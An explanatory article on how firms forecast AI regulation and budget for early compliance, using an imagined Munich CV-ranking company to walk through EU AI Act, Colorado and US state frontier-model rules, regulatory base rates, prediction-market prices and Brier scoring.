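# How firms forecast AI regulation and what it costs to comply early

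## What firms try to predict, and which AI rules exist in December 2026

Anticipatory compliance is spending money or changing a product to meet a rule before that rule legally binds the firm. It happens when legislatures leave a gap between passing a law and applying it, and companies did it ahead of data protection and environmental rules before there were laws specific to artificial intelligence. Whether to comply early has become a more pressing question since 2024, as the European Union, South Korea and several American states have passed AI statutes whose duties start in stages, some of them years after the vote. A firm facing such a statute has to forecast what the rule will become and budget accordingly.

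An imaginary software company in Munich has 80 employees and yearly sales of €12 million. Its product reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers in Germany, Colorado and Brazil. In December 2026 it is drawing up next year's budget. The heaviest duties for hiring software in Germany begin on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027. Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The company could start on the European paperwork now, wait until the standards bodies finish the technical standards, or build one product to the strictest of the rules and sell it everywhere.

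### The five forecasts

A firm's choice of whether to comply early depends on five predictions: whether a legislature will adopt the rule, when it will apply, what it will require, how strictly authorities will enforce it, and whether other countries will follow.

Firms must predict whether a bill will become law when it has passed only one chamber, as Brazil's had in December 2024. In the United States, they must also consider that Congress could override state laws. *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, a briefing for New York businesses by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, presents the national debate over federal preemption as one of its two takeaways.

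The date a law takes effect can change even after it passes. The EU first set August 2026 as the date for its rules on hiring software, then moved it. A pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI might also delay Colorado's new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), written in May.

A firm can also know when a rule takes effect without knowing exactly what it will require. Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what an employer must tell a rejected applicant and how a human must review the decision. The duties start the same day, so the Munich company may not learn the final details until they take effect.

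Enforcement is the hardest of the five to predict from a statute, though statutes do give some clues. In Colorado, only the attorney general can bring a case under the new law, and until 2030 a firm with a fixable violation normally gets 60 days to fix it, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post, which suggests there will be few cases in the first year. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its high-risk duties. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €12 million could be fined up to €360,000.

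Firms can reuse more of their European compliance work if other countries adopt similar rules. If Brazil does, one technical file might serve both markets.

### From proposal to application date

In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then amend it and must agree on a single text. The law is adopted when both have voted for that text. It is then published in the Official Journal and afterwards enters into force, which is when it becomes law. A duty starts to bind firms on its application date, which is often years after entry into force. One law can have several application dates.

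The July 2026 amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, went from proposal to entry into force in just over eight months. The law firm Cooley dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025. Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, the presidents of both signed on 8 July, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The AI Act itself took more than three years, from April 2021 to 1 August 2024. Its entry into force cost the CV company nothing that day, because the bans on certain practices applied six months later and the duties for hiring software will apply more than three years later.

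American states can move much faster than the European Union. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, Colorado's bill was under deliberation on 1 May 2026, the General Assembly passed it on 12 May and the governor signed it on 14 May. Companies that watch the regulatory pipeline, meaning the rules lawmakers have proposed but neither finished nor withdrawn, therefore get very uneven notice. They had eight months to read the European amendments in draft and about two weeks to read Colorado's.

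A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the application date can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Hiring software changes often, so the Munich company could lose this exemption quickly, and it also has to guess how much retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, which matters if the company has a city government as a customer.

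### How a high-risk system gets to market

Most of the work for Germany goes into the conformity assessment, a check by the maker or an outside body that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. EU law has long used such checks for toys and medical devices. The AI Act extends them to high-risk systems, which have its heaviest product duties and include recruitment software. A provider can argue that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, but it must still document its reasoning and register the system. That argument is of little use here, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

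The company starts with risk management, listing the ways its ranking could harm applicants' safety or fundamental rights, for instance by marking down people with career gaps. It estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, changes the product to reduce it, and repeats the process for as long as the product is on sale.

The Act also requires a technical file that describes the system's purpose, design, training data and test results, and how a person can oversee it, in enough detail for an authority to check. A written quality management system must record who is responsible for what and how the company controls changes. The July amendments let all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest firms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that several other reliefs, including shorter documentation templates,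 now apply to companies with up to 749 staff that stay under limits on turnover or assets.

The company tests accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack against thresholds it set beforehand, and it checks for bias. Bias checks can require data on ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law normally bars companies from processing. The amendments allow providers to process such data where strictly necessary, under safeguards, and legislators made the permission available early so that providers could do this work "in preparation for compliance".

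A maker of hiring software carries out its own conformity assessment, comparing its quality system and technical file with the Act's requirements. Outside assessors, which EU law calls notified bodies, assess some products and some biometric systems. The EU's new list of assessor codes covers no other stand-alone use. After the assessment, the software maker signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. It must monitor the system's performance after the sale, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

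The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that supply the missing detail. A firm that follows them is legally presumed to have met the requirement. Following them is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't must convince the authorities by other means that it complies.

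A standard passes through drafting, public consultation and a vote of the national standards bodies. After publication, the Commission must still harmonise it before it carries legal weight. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that by 10 July 2026 only the quality management standard had passed its final vote. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were out for consultation until 30 July, and those on bias and data quality were due to go out in September. A company that started work that summer could build its quality system on a nearly finished text but had only a draft to guide its risk process.

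### The rules as they stand

Three American state laws apply to a much smaller group, the developers of frontier models, which the laws define by the computing power used in training. California came first. Its Governor's Office announced the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*). New York now requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit.

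| Rule | Main duties | Application date | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | No social scoring of certain kinds, among other bans; no sexual deepfakes of real people without consent; no child abuse material | 2 February 2025; the last two bans from 2 December 2026 | Providers and users of AI systems |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | Documentation; risk evaluation for the most powerful models | 2 August 2025 | Providers of models usable for many tasks |
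| EU AI Act, transparency | Telling people they face a chatbot; labelling deepfakes; machine-readable marks on AI content | 2 August 2026; marks by 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | Providers and users of such systems |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Risk management, documentation, conformity assessment, registration | 2 December 2027 | Mainly providers, with lighter duties for users, in hiring, credit, education and similar fields |
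| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products | Risk management, documentation, conformity assessment | 2 August 2028 | Makers of products such as medical devices and toys |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Notice of generative and high-impact AI; risk management for high-impact systems | 22 January 2026 | Firms offering AI in South Korea, including foreign ones |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework only above $500 million in revenue |
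| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure statement; published framework and yearly outside audit | Statement 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Developers above both thresholds |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Documentation for users; notice to people affected; explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision; human review where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 | Developers and users of tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, credit, housing, insurance, health care, education or public services |

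Colorado's entry replaces the state's broader 2024 AI Act, which never took effect.

Fines may not begin on the date in the third column. South Korea's government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. New York looks stricter. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the large developers pay the running costs of the office that oversees them.

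### Early compliance, ordinary compliance and work for customers

Compliance is anticipatory if a firm does the work before the rule takes effect. If the Munich company drafts documentation for its Colorado customers in December 2026, it is complying early, but the same document becomes part of ordinary compliance on 1 January. Its European risk file will count as early work until December 2027. Supporting staff in learning about AI has been an ordinary duty in the EU since February 2025, although the July amendments softened it. Early work carries the risk that the rule will change before it takes effect. After Colorado replaced its 2024 Act, the law firm Proskauer told employers who had been preparing for the old date of 30 June 2026 to turn their planning to the new law.

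Firms also do many of the same things because customers ask. A German bank might refuse to buy the CV software without a bias report, and the company would then write one even if the law didn't require it. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects something similar in New York, where the RAISE Act doesn't cover most businesses but may affect them through the checks that customers run on their suppliers. The frontier laws grew out of voluntary practice. New York's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information.

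If the bank's contract already pays for the bias report, counting the report as a cost of early compliance overstates that cost. Colorado's new statute leaves the state's anti-discrimination law in place, lets courts divide fault between the maker of a hiring tool and the employer using it, and voids contract terms that would shift that liability from one to the other. A bias test therefore protects the company now, before any AI duty applies. Only spending that neither current law nor a customer requires is anticipatory, and for the Munich company that is mainly the European technical file and quality system.

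## Estimating whether and when a proposed rule will take effect

The Munich company knows when the rules will apply in Germany, unless the EU moves the date again, but it has no date for Brazil, where the bill could still fail. To budget for Brazil, it needs a rough date and the probability that the bill will take effect. Forecasters estimate these by writing a question with a deadline, finding out how often similar proposals succeeded, and adjusting that rate for what they know about this one. They record their answer and score it later.

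### Writing the question

A good forecasting question has an answer that anybody can check once the deadline passes, such as "Will Brazil's president sign a law with duties for makers of hiring software by 31 December 2027?" The question "Will Brazil regulate AI?" is too vague, because people could still disagree about the answer after the event.

Even contracts that people bet money on can be vaguely worded. In 2009 the betting exchange Intrade ran a contract on whether the United States would establish a cap-and-trade scheme, which caps emissions and lets companies trade permits, by the end of 2010. Legal Planet's *Cap-and-Trade* pointed out that traders couldn't tell whether a scheme created by the Environmental Protection Agency under existing law would count, or how far along a scheme had to be.

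Recent questions on AI law have more precise rules. One on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, asks whether Congress will override state AI laws. Its rules exclude executive orders but count a law with only a narrow override clause. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked whether a court would block any part of California's frontier AI law before 10 October 2026. A temporary order or a settlement that stopped enforcement counted if it had taken effect.

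A firm also has to choose which event to forecast, because a final rule may never bind anyone for long. The Shadow SEC, a group that comments on the work of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, complained that the commission proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules entirely a little over two years after adopting them. For a budget, the useful event is usually the date the rule starts to apply. Suppose the company puts the chance that Brazil adopts the law by the end of 2027 at 50% and, if it does, the chance that the hiring duties apply by the end of 2028 at 60%. The chance that those duties bind the company by the end of 2028 is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. This ignores the small chance that Brazil both adopts and applies the law during 2028.

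### How often US agencies finish the rules they announce

A base rate is how often an event happened in similar past cases. The largest count for proposed rules covers American federal agencies. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) traced 42,934 rules through the Unified Agenda, an official list of the rules that agencies are working on, published twice a year and available electronically since 1995. Each rule keeps one identification number, so the researchers could follow it from the agency's first announcement until the agency published a final version or withdrew it. In between, the agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments for 30 to 60 days and has to consider them.

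By spring 2023 agencies had resolved 39,735 of these rules. About 67% ended in at least one final rule and 30% in withdrawal. In the other 3%, the agency finalised part of the proposal and withdrew the rest. Rules that became final took 21 months on average, and withdrawn rules took 41. The whole-sample average of 29 months includes 3,199 rules that were still pending, whose final durations were unknown. Agencies had put about a quarter of all the rules on hold for at least a year.

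The average wait for a final rule is longer than the typical wait because a few very slow rules raise the average. Half of the rules that became final did so within 12 months.

A firm should use a narrower base rate if it can. Chang and colleagues estimated the chance of success by topic, and the estimates ranged from 34% to 78%, with fishing rules at the top and drug labelling, telecommunications and aviation near the bottom. In an average quarter, agencies had not yet published a draft for almost half of the pending rules. If a firm starts forecasting only when it reads a draft, the proposal has already got further than many in the sample, so 67% may be too low an estimate of its chance of success.

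The base rate may also be out of date. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026) counts 2,102 proposed federal rules in 2023, 1,769 in 2024 and 1,498 in 2025. An administration that proposes fewer rules might finish a larger or smaller share of them, and data that stop in spring 2023 can't show which.

### A proposal that is still pending after 30 months

Withdrawn rules spend about twice as long in the pipeline as successful ones, so a long wait is evidence that a rule will be withdrawn. If an American agency announced a rule on hiring software 30 months ago and hasn't finished it, the Munich company can estimate the rule's chances of success by assuming that waiting times are exponential. This means that a rule's chance of being resolved in the next month stays the same however long it has already waited.

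Of 100 such proposals, 67 would become final, after an average of 21 months, and 33 would end without becoming final, after an average of 41 months. If these times are exponentially distributed, the share still pending after 30 months is e^(−30/21), or 24%, of the first group and e^(−30/41), or 48%, of the second, which is about 16 proposals in each. A proposal still pending after 30 months therefore has about a 50% chance of becoming final, down from 67% at the start.

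Of the proposals that will eventually become final rules, 44% do so in any 12 months. A proposal with a 50% chance of becoming final therefore has a 22% chance (0.44 × 50%) of doing so within the next year.

| Months already pending | Chance it ever becomes final | Chance it becomes final in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 29% |
| 12 | 61% | 26% |
| 30 | 50% | 22% |
| 60 | 34% | 15% |

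The exponential assumption is rough. It implies that half of successful rules finish within about 15 months, but half actually finished within 12. It also implies that the standard deviation of waiting times equals their average. For successful rules, the standard deviation was 878 days and the average was 640, so very quick and very slow rules are both more common than the table implies. A firm that needs a better estimate can instead use the Unified Agenda, which is public, to find the agency's past rules that were still pending after 30 months and count how many became final.

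### Bills in legislatures

These rates don't apply to bills. An agency usually announces a rule because a statute requires it to act or because it has decided to use its existing powers, while a legislator can introduce a bill that has no prospect of a majority. Members of the 118th US Congress (2023–2024) introduced about 16,000 bills, and fewer than 300 (under 2%) became law. Congressional committees never take up most bills, so a bill that has come out of committee or passed one chamber needs a separate base rate, calculated from bills that got equally far.

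The 2% also understates the chance that an idea becomes law, because legislators often fold one bill into another or bring it back in a weaker form. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to build in specific controls. A year later he signed SB 53, which covers similar developers but mainly requires transparency. Someone who correctly forecast that SB 1047 would not become law could still have been unprepared for SB 53. The veto also drew attention away from other laws. Linklaters, a law firm, told its clients that Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the same session, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarking.

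### Adjusting for signals

Once the company has a base rate, it can adjust that rate for news about the particular proposal. The tidiest way is to multiply odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company finds 50 earlier Brazilian bills that had reached the same stage, and that 10 of them became law within a year. The base rate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a committee of the lower house approves the AI bill. If committees had approved 60% of the bills that went on to pass and 15% of those that didn't, approval was four times as common among the bills that passed. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, which is the 50% in the example above.

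The method goes wrong if the company counts the same news twice. A committee vote will produce a press release from the sponsor, an alert from a law firm and a bulletin from a trade body within a few days, but these are one signal.

Published drafts and official timetables are usually the best place to start because they come from the people writing the rule, but their dates tend to be too early. Agencies list the rules they hope to write, and those lists included the one in four rules that spent at least a year on hold. The political calendar also helps with timing. According to *The Cinderella Constraint*, a Mercatus Center paper, since 1948 the number of pages in the US government's daily register of rules has tended to rise in the quarter after a presidential election, as an outgoing administration hurries to finish its rules.

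A consultation is good evidence of what a rule will require but weaker evidence of whether it will take effect. Most respondents have a lot to gain or lose, so a firm that reads only the responses may overestimate the opposition.

A sponsor's concessions and changes in who supports a bill are better evidence of whether it will become law than the sponsor's confidence, since sponsors have every reason to sound confident. In September 2025, before Governor Newsom had decided on SB 53, the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* judged that he was more likely to sign it than its predecessor, SB 1047. SB 53 had dropped the mandatory controls and followed the recommendations of the governor's own working group, and the AI company Anthropic had endorsed it. SB 1047 had faced lobbying from industry and pressure from national Democratic leaders. Newsom signed SB 53. The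 center was not neutral, since its affiliated action fund had co-sponsored SB 1047, but readers could check each of its points against the text of the bill.

Law firms and consultants publish many of the free trackers that companies rely on. They read the texts closely and report changes quickly. They also sell compliance work, and clients buy more of it when they think a rule is close, so these advisers may overstate how likely or how near a rule is. This bias is inferred from their incentives, not measured. To guard against it, a company can take the legal facts from the tracker and the probability from another source, or ask the adviser for a percentage and keep a record of how those percentages turn out.

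Trade bodies and campaign groups have the same problem as advisers in some years and the opposite one in others. A trade body may stress the threat from a bill when it wants members to pay for a campaign, and its own influence when the campaign is over. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, highlights totals of rules and pages in its weekly tracker. These totals are useful, but they are little help in judging whether any one proposal will survive.

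Companies with lobbyists can ask officials and legislators directly whether and when a proposed rule will take effect. This is often the earliest information available, but it comes from people who want something from the company, perhaps its support or its silence, and who may tell each visitor what that visitor hopes to hear. A firm can give an account more weight if an opponent of the bill says the same.

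### Betting prices as forecasts

A contract that pays $1 if a law passes and trades at 30 cents implies about a 30% chance of passage. Such prices combine information from many people and are free to look up, so a firm without a policy team might be tempted to use them directly.

Intrade's carbon contract is the best-studied case. At one point in 2009, traders put the chance of an American cap-and-trade scheme at 20% by the end of that year and 50% by the end of 2010. The main bill, Waxman-Markey, passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

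The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used prediction-market prices to estimate how Waxman-Markey would have affected individual companies, according to a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. Share prices should move with the bill's chances, so if the chance of passage rises by ten points in a day and a company's shares fall 0.2% more than expected, certain passage would cost that company about 2% of its value. Meng and Rode found that companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying over the bill. In their model, lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points, and the average return on it exceeded 400%.

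If a firm lobbies on a proposed rule, the probability that the rule takes effect depends partly on the firm's own actions. The firm should write down whether its forecast assumes that its own campaign goes ahead.

Share prices by themselves are harder to interpret. If investors already thought a law was 80% likely to pass, the price change on the day it passes reflects only the remaining 20 percentage points. Sautner, Ladika and Pazaj (2025) studied the Paris climate agreement in *Addressing Anticipation Effects in Finance* and found that ignoring such expectations can distort the size of an estimated effect and even reverse its sign. Investors may also misjudge what a rule will do. *Anticipated versus Realized Benefits* compared share-price reactions to a change in US trade law with the benefits that companies later received, and found that the reactions predicted the benefits poorly.

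Markets on AI laws are much smaller than the stock market, so a little trading can move their prices a lot. In May 2026, Polymarket, a betting site, had a contract on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027. BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a page that copies Polymarket's data, showed a price of 27% when people had traded $98,100 in total. By 30 May the price was 13%, with about $99,000 traded, according to *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026). The estimated chance had halved on roughly $1,000 of trading, which is too little to justify changing a firm's budget.

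Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has a contract on whether AI regulation will become law by 1 January 2027. Octagon AI, which analyses Kalshi's markets, recorded prices between 20% and 32% and only 1,235 contracts traded. At one point a "yes" contract cost 32 cents and a "no" contract cost 73 cents. Each pays $1 if correct, so these prices implied a probability between 27% and 32%.

The two sites' questions also differed. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reproduces Kalshi's rules, under which the law must restrict products built on large language models, for instance by banning them, limiting how developers train them or preventing certain uses. A federal law that only required safety reports, as SB 53 mostly does, probably wouldn't count, so a company that started preparing for disclosure duties because it read "32% chance of AI regulation" would have misread the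 contract.

| Question | Forecast | Result or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 becomes law | 26% on Manifold before the veto | No, September 2024 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 51% on Manifold early in the year | Yes |
| US enacts an AI safety bill | 27%, then 13%, on Polymarket in May 2026 | End of 2026 |
| US law restricts language-model products | 20–32% on Kalshi | 1 January 2027 |
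| US mandates safety checks on AI models | 35% on Metaculus in August 2025 | 20 January 2029 |

The first row comes from Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* and the last from Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use betting. The Metaculus question is the broadest of the five, since a statute, a regulation or an executive order would each count, and it allows more than three years. Those differences alone could explain why its figure is the highest of the three national ones.

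### Recording and scoring

The company should write down each forecast with its date, its reasons and the event that would settle it, then revise it on a fixed schedule, say every quarter. Without a record, people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

Forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Early in 2025, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51%. The question resolved as "yes" on 4 October, after Newsom signed SB 53, so the forecast scores (0.51 − 1)², or 0.24. That is barely better than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to everything. Manifold's 26% for SB 1047 scores (0.26 − 0)², or 0.07. The average of the two is 0.15, which is better than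 0.25, but two questions are far too few to judge a forecaster.

The date of a forecast matters as much as the probability it gives. On Metaculus' question about SB 1047 (2024), 118 forecasters ended at 1%, which would give them an error score of almost zero. But the question closed on 30 September, the day after the veto, so the 1% mostly reflects news of the veto. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* had already resolved as "no". A fair test uses forecasts made equally far ahead of the event, such as six months before the deadline.

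A firm should also compare its scores with what it would get by always forecasting the base rate. Answering 67% for every new American agency rule would give an average score of about 0.22. If the firm's own forecasts don't beat that over a few dozen rules, it would do better to use the base rate, which takes less effort. Answering 2% for every bill in Congress would give an average of about 0.02, so a firm shouldn't average its scores for rules and bills together.

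### What firms do while a rule is pending

The procedure assumes that firms should respond more to proposals that are more likely to succeed. Chang and colleagues also tested whether firms do this. They had to determine which proposals mattered to each company, but 43,000 rules and thousands of firms were too many to match by hand.

An algorithm called Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which groups words that often appear together, sorted the text of the proposals into 100 topics. One topic included words such as "loan" and "mortgage", and another "tuna" and "turtle". The same algorithm then measured how much of each company's quarterly call with investors fell under each topic. A company's exposure is the share of its call on a topic multiplied by the amount of pending rulemaking on that topic, summed over all 100 topics. If a bank spends 70% of its call on lending and 30% on securities, and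 agencies have 40 pending rules on lending and 20 on securities, its exposure is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20, or 34.

The matching is crude in places, so some of what the researchers measured as exposure to financial rules is just companies discussing their own finances. The algorithm assigned 41% of a July 2014 call by GSI Technology, an electronics company, to the topic of banking credit and income taxes because the executives spent the call on the firm's accounts. That topic ranked first in about half of all calls.

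They compared each firm with itself over time, from 2008 to 2021, after removing trends in its industry. They also controlled for the firm's size, finances and existing regulatory burden. When a firm's exposure rose by one standard deviation, its cost of goods sold rose by 0.31% of total assets, its overheads rose by 0.10%, and its net income fell by 0.11%. Capital investment fell by 0.085% of assets, a cut of about 4%, since firms in the sample invested a little over 2% of their assets on average. In slides presented in 2024, Chang and colleagues also reported that exposed firms held more cash.

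The effects came mainly from proposals that were likely to succeed or that agencies had marked as significant, meaning they raised new legal issues or would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. The table shows the change, as a percentage of assets, for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to each group of proposals.

| Proposals counted | Overheads | Cost of goods sold | Net income |
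|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.10 | +0.31 | −0.11 |
| Likelier half | +0.25 | +0.70 | −0.22 |
| Less likely half | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Significant rules | +0.24 | +0.36 | −0.45 |
| Other rules | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.22 | −0.01 (not significant) |

Firms reacted to likely and major proposals and hardly at all to unlikely ones. The evidence is stronger for costs than for profits, because the two profit estimates, −0.22 and −0.13, are close given their margins of error. The researchers can't rule out that unlikely proposals hurt profits too.

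The fall in investment came almost entirely from unusual proposals, whose topics were far from what the agency normally regulates. Exposure to these proposals cut investment by 0.29% of assets, while exposure to ordinary ones had no measurable effect. Chang and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, with managers putting off spending they can't reverse when they can't tell what a proposal will turn into. Many proposed AI rules would count as unusual, since few agencies have regulated this kind of software before.

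Small firms bore most of the cost. The effect on overheads and cost of goods sold was 30% to 78% smaller for firms above the median size in their industry. The researchers found no increase for the largest fifth of firms; large companies already have compliance departments that can review another draft rule.

The lobbying results in *Follow the Pipeline* changed between versions. The abstract of an earlier version, which used 41,000 proposals, reported that exposed firms spent more on lobbying. In the 2024 version, exposure made no difference to whether a firm lobbied, and exposed firms that did lobby spent about $100,000 a year less. The findings on costs and investment appear in both versions.

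The design can't prove that the proposals caused the changes, because agencies don't assign rules at random. An industry in trouble might see its costs rise just as regulators take an interest in it, and the controls reduce that risk without removing it. Chang and colleagues calculated the likelihood measure from how the proposals eventually turned out, comparing rules from the same agency, year and level of importance, so it contains information that no firm had at the time. The accounts also don't show whether the extra overheads paid for early compliance, legal advice or something unrelated. The exposure measure treats proposals to loosen and tighten rules the same. The study covers companies that hold investor calls, which leaves out firms the size of the one in Munich.

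Studies of single rules have found mixed results. *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, by Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues, followed banks while regulators were still negotiating Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. The banks lobbied against the proposal, changed their financial reporting, and altered their business models to reduce their exposure to it. Some of this was avoidance rather than early compliance, and a study of total spending alone would not separate the two.

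*Anticipatory Effects of Regulation in Open Access* reports no early response to regulation. It compares neighbouring groundwater agencies in California that face different future limits on pumping, under a law that doesn't yet bind. Users facing stricter limits neither cut back early nor rushed to pump more while they could, and they invested in water-intensive uses at the same rate as users facing looser limits. The paper's explanation is that users strongly prefer money now to money later, so even a near-certain rule was too far away to change what they did.

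## Allowing for rules that are delayed, rewritten or withdrawn

A firm can correctly forecast that a rule will pass and still budget badly, because the rule may change before it applies. US agencies withdraw about 30% of the rules they announce, and legislatures sometimes postpone or rewrite laws they have already passed. Lawmakers added a new category of regulated companies to the EU AI Act while negotiating it, and in July 2026 they postponed its heaviest duties six days before those duties would have started.

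### Five plans for the same law

Suppose the Munich company had written a new compliance plan at each stage, using only the official texts available at the time. The table compares each plan with the law as it stands in December 2026.

| Stage | Date for hiring software | Scope | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 proposal | Second half of 2024 at the earliest. Wrong by about three years | Hiring software is high-risk: right. No rules for general-purpose models: wrong | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, self-assessment: right. Fines of up to €20 million even for a small firm: wrong |
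| 2022–23 negotiations | Two years after entry into force (Parliament) or three (Council). Both too early, the Council's by four months | Rules for general-purpose models: right. A way out for listed systems that pose little risk: right, but closed to software that profiles people | Core duties: right. Parliament's wide duty on users to assess effects on fundamental rights: mostly wrong for private employers |
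| 2024 law | 2 August 2026. Wrong by 16 months | Hiring software: right. Machinery under the Act's full high-risk duties: wrong | Core duties: right. Strict staff-training duty and full quality system for small firms: both later softened |
| November 2025 proposal | Six months after the Commission found that enough support was available, and 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final date was right, the earlier trigger wrong | No registration for listed systems that escape the high-risk label: wrong. No new bans: wrong | Simpler quality system for small firms: right. No staff-training duty on firms: wrong |
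| July 2026 regulation | 2 December 2027, the current date | Current law | Current law |

The Commission gave the first date in 2021, when it said the rules could apply from the second half of 2024 at the earliest. A more careful forecaster would have started from the usual length of EU negotiations. *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper by the technology trade body DIGITALEUROPE, puts the average at around 20 months for laws negotiated between 2019 and 2024. Twenty months from April 2021, plus the proposed two-year transition, gives roughly January 2025. The rules are now due to apply 35 months later than that. The AI Act took 39 months to reach publication, which added 19 months, and the 2026 amendment added the other 16. The 20-month average includes many simple laws, so it was too short for forecasting a contested law on a new technology.

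The 2021 draft left out general-purpose models because it classified AI systems by their intended purpose, and a model that can write poems or screen CVs has no single purpose. The Council began working on general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and agreed a position covering them in December 2022. Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023. A developer of these models would therefore have budgeted nothing for compliance in 2021, but its duties started in August 2025, more than two years before those of any company making hiring software.

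The Munich company would have predicted the content of the rules more accurately than their dates. Every version treated recruitment software as high-risk and required risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, so early work on these requirements would still have been useful. The maximum fine changed far more. For most breaches, the 2021 draft set it at €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever was higher. Under the final law, the company faces at most €360,000.

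### Why the date moved

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write the technical standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act was final. It had to revise the request in June 2025 to match the finished text. The standards bodies then missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to amend the Act. Rewriting the law was thus one reason its date slipped.

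Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. In *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Armangau quotes Hanane Taidi, head of a trade body for testing companies, who pointed out that outside assessors couldn't get official status until those authorities existed. The delay mattered less to the Munich company, which assesses its own software, than to makers of medical devices.

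The third reason was cost. The European Union explains in the preamble to the amending regulation that keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant rise in costs because standards, guidance and authorities were all late. The Commission's estimate of the saving is weak. The Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to follow parts of the Act early, and asked how much more compliance would cost without standards. A fifth expected a rise of at least 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and the rest gave no figure. It derived an average of 34% and a saving of €68–204 million a year from these answers. Counting the firms that gave no figure as expecting no rise produces the 34% average, and leaving them out gives about 57%. The percentages could also come from as few as 15 answers. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, called the savings estimates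 for the whole digital package overly simplistic and one-sided.

Political pressure determined when the Commission acted on these problems. In June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the EU's ministerial meetings, formally proposed to "stop the clock" on the Act. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the idea. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that year that pressure also came from the US government and from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. On 3 July the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, but it proposed a delay on 19 November.

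### What a firm could have seen beforehand

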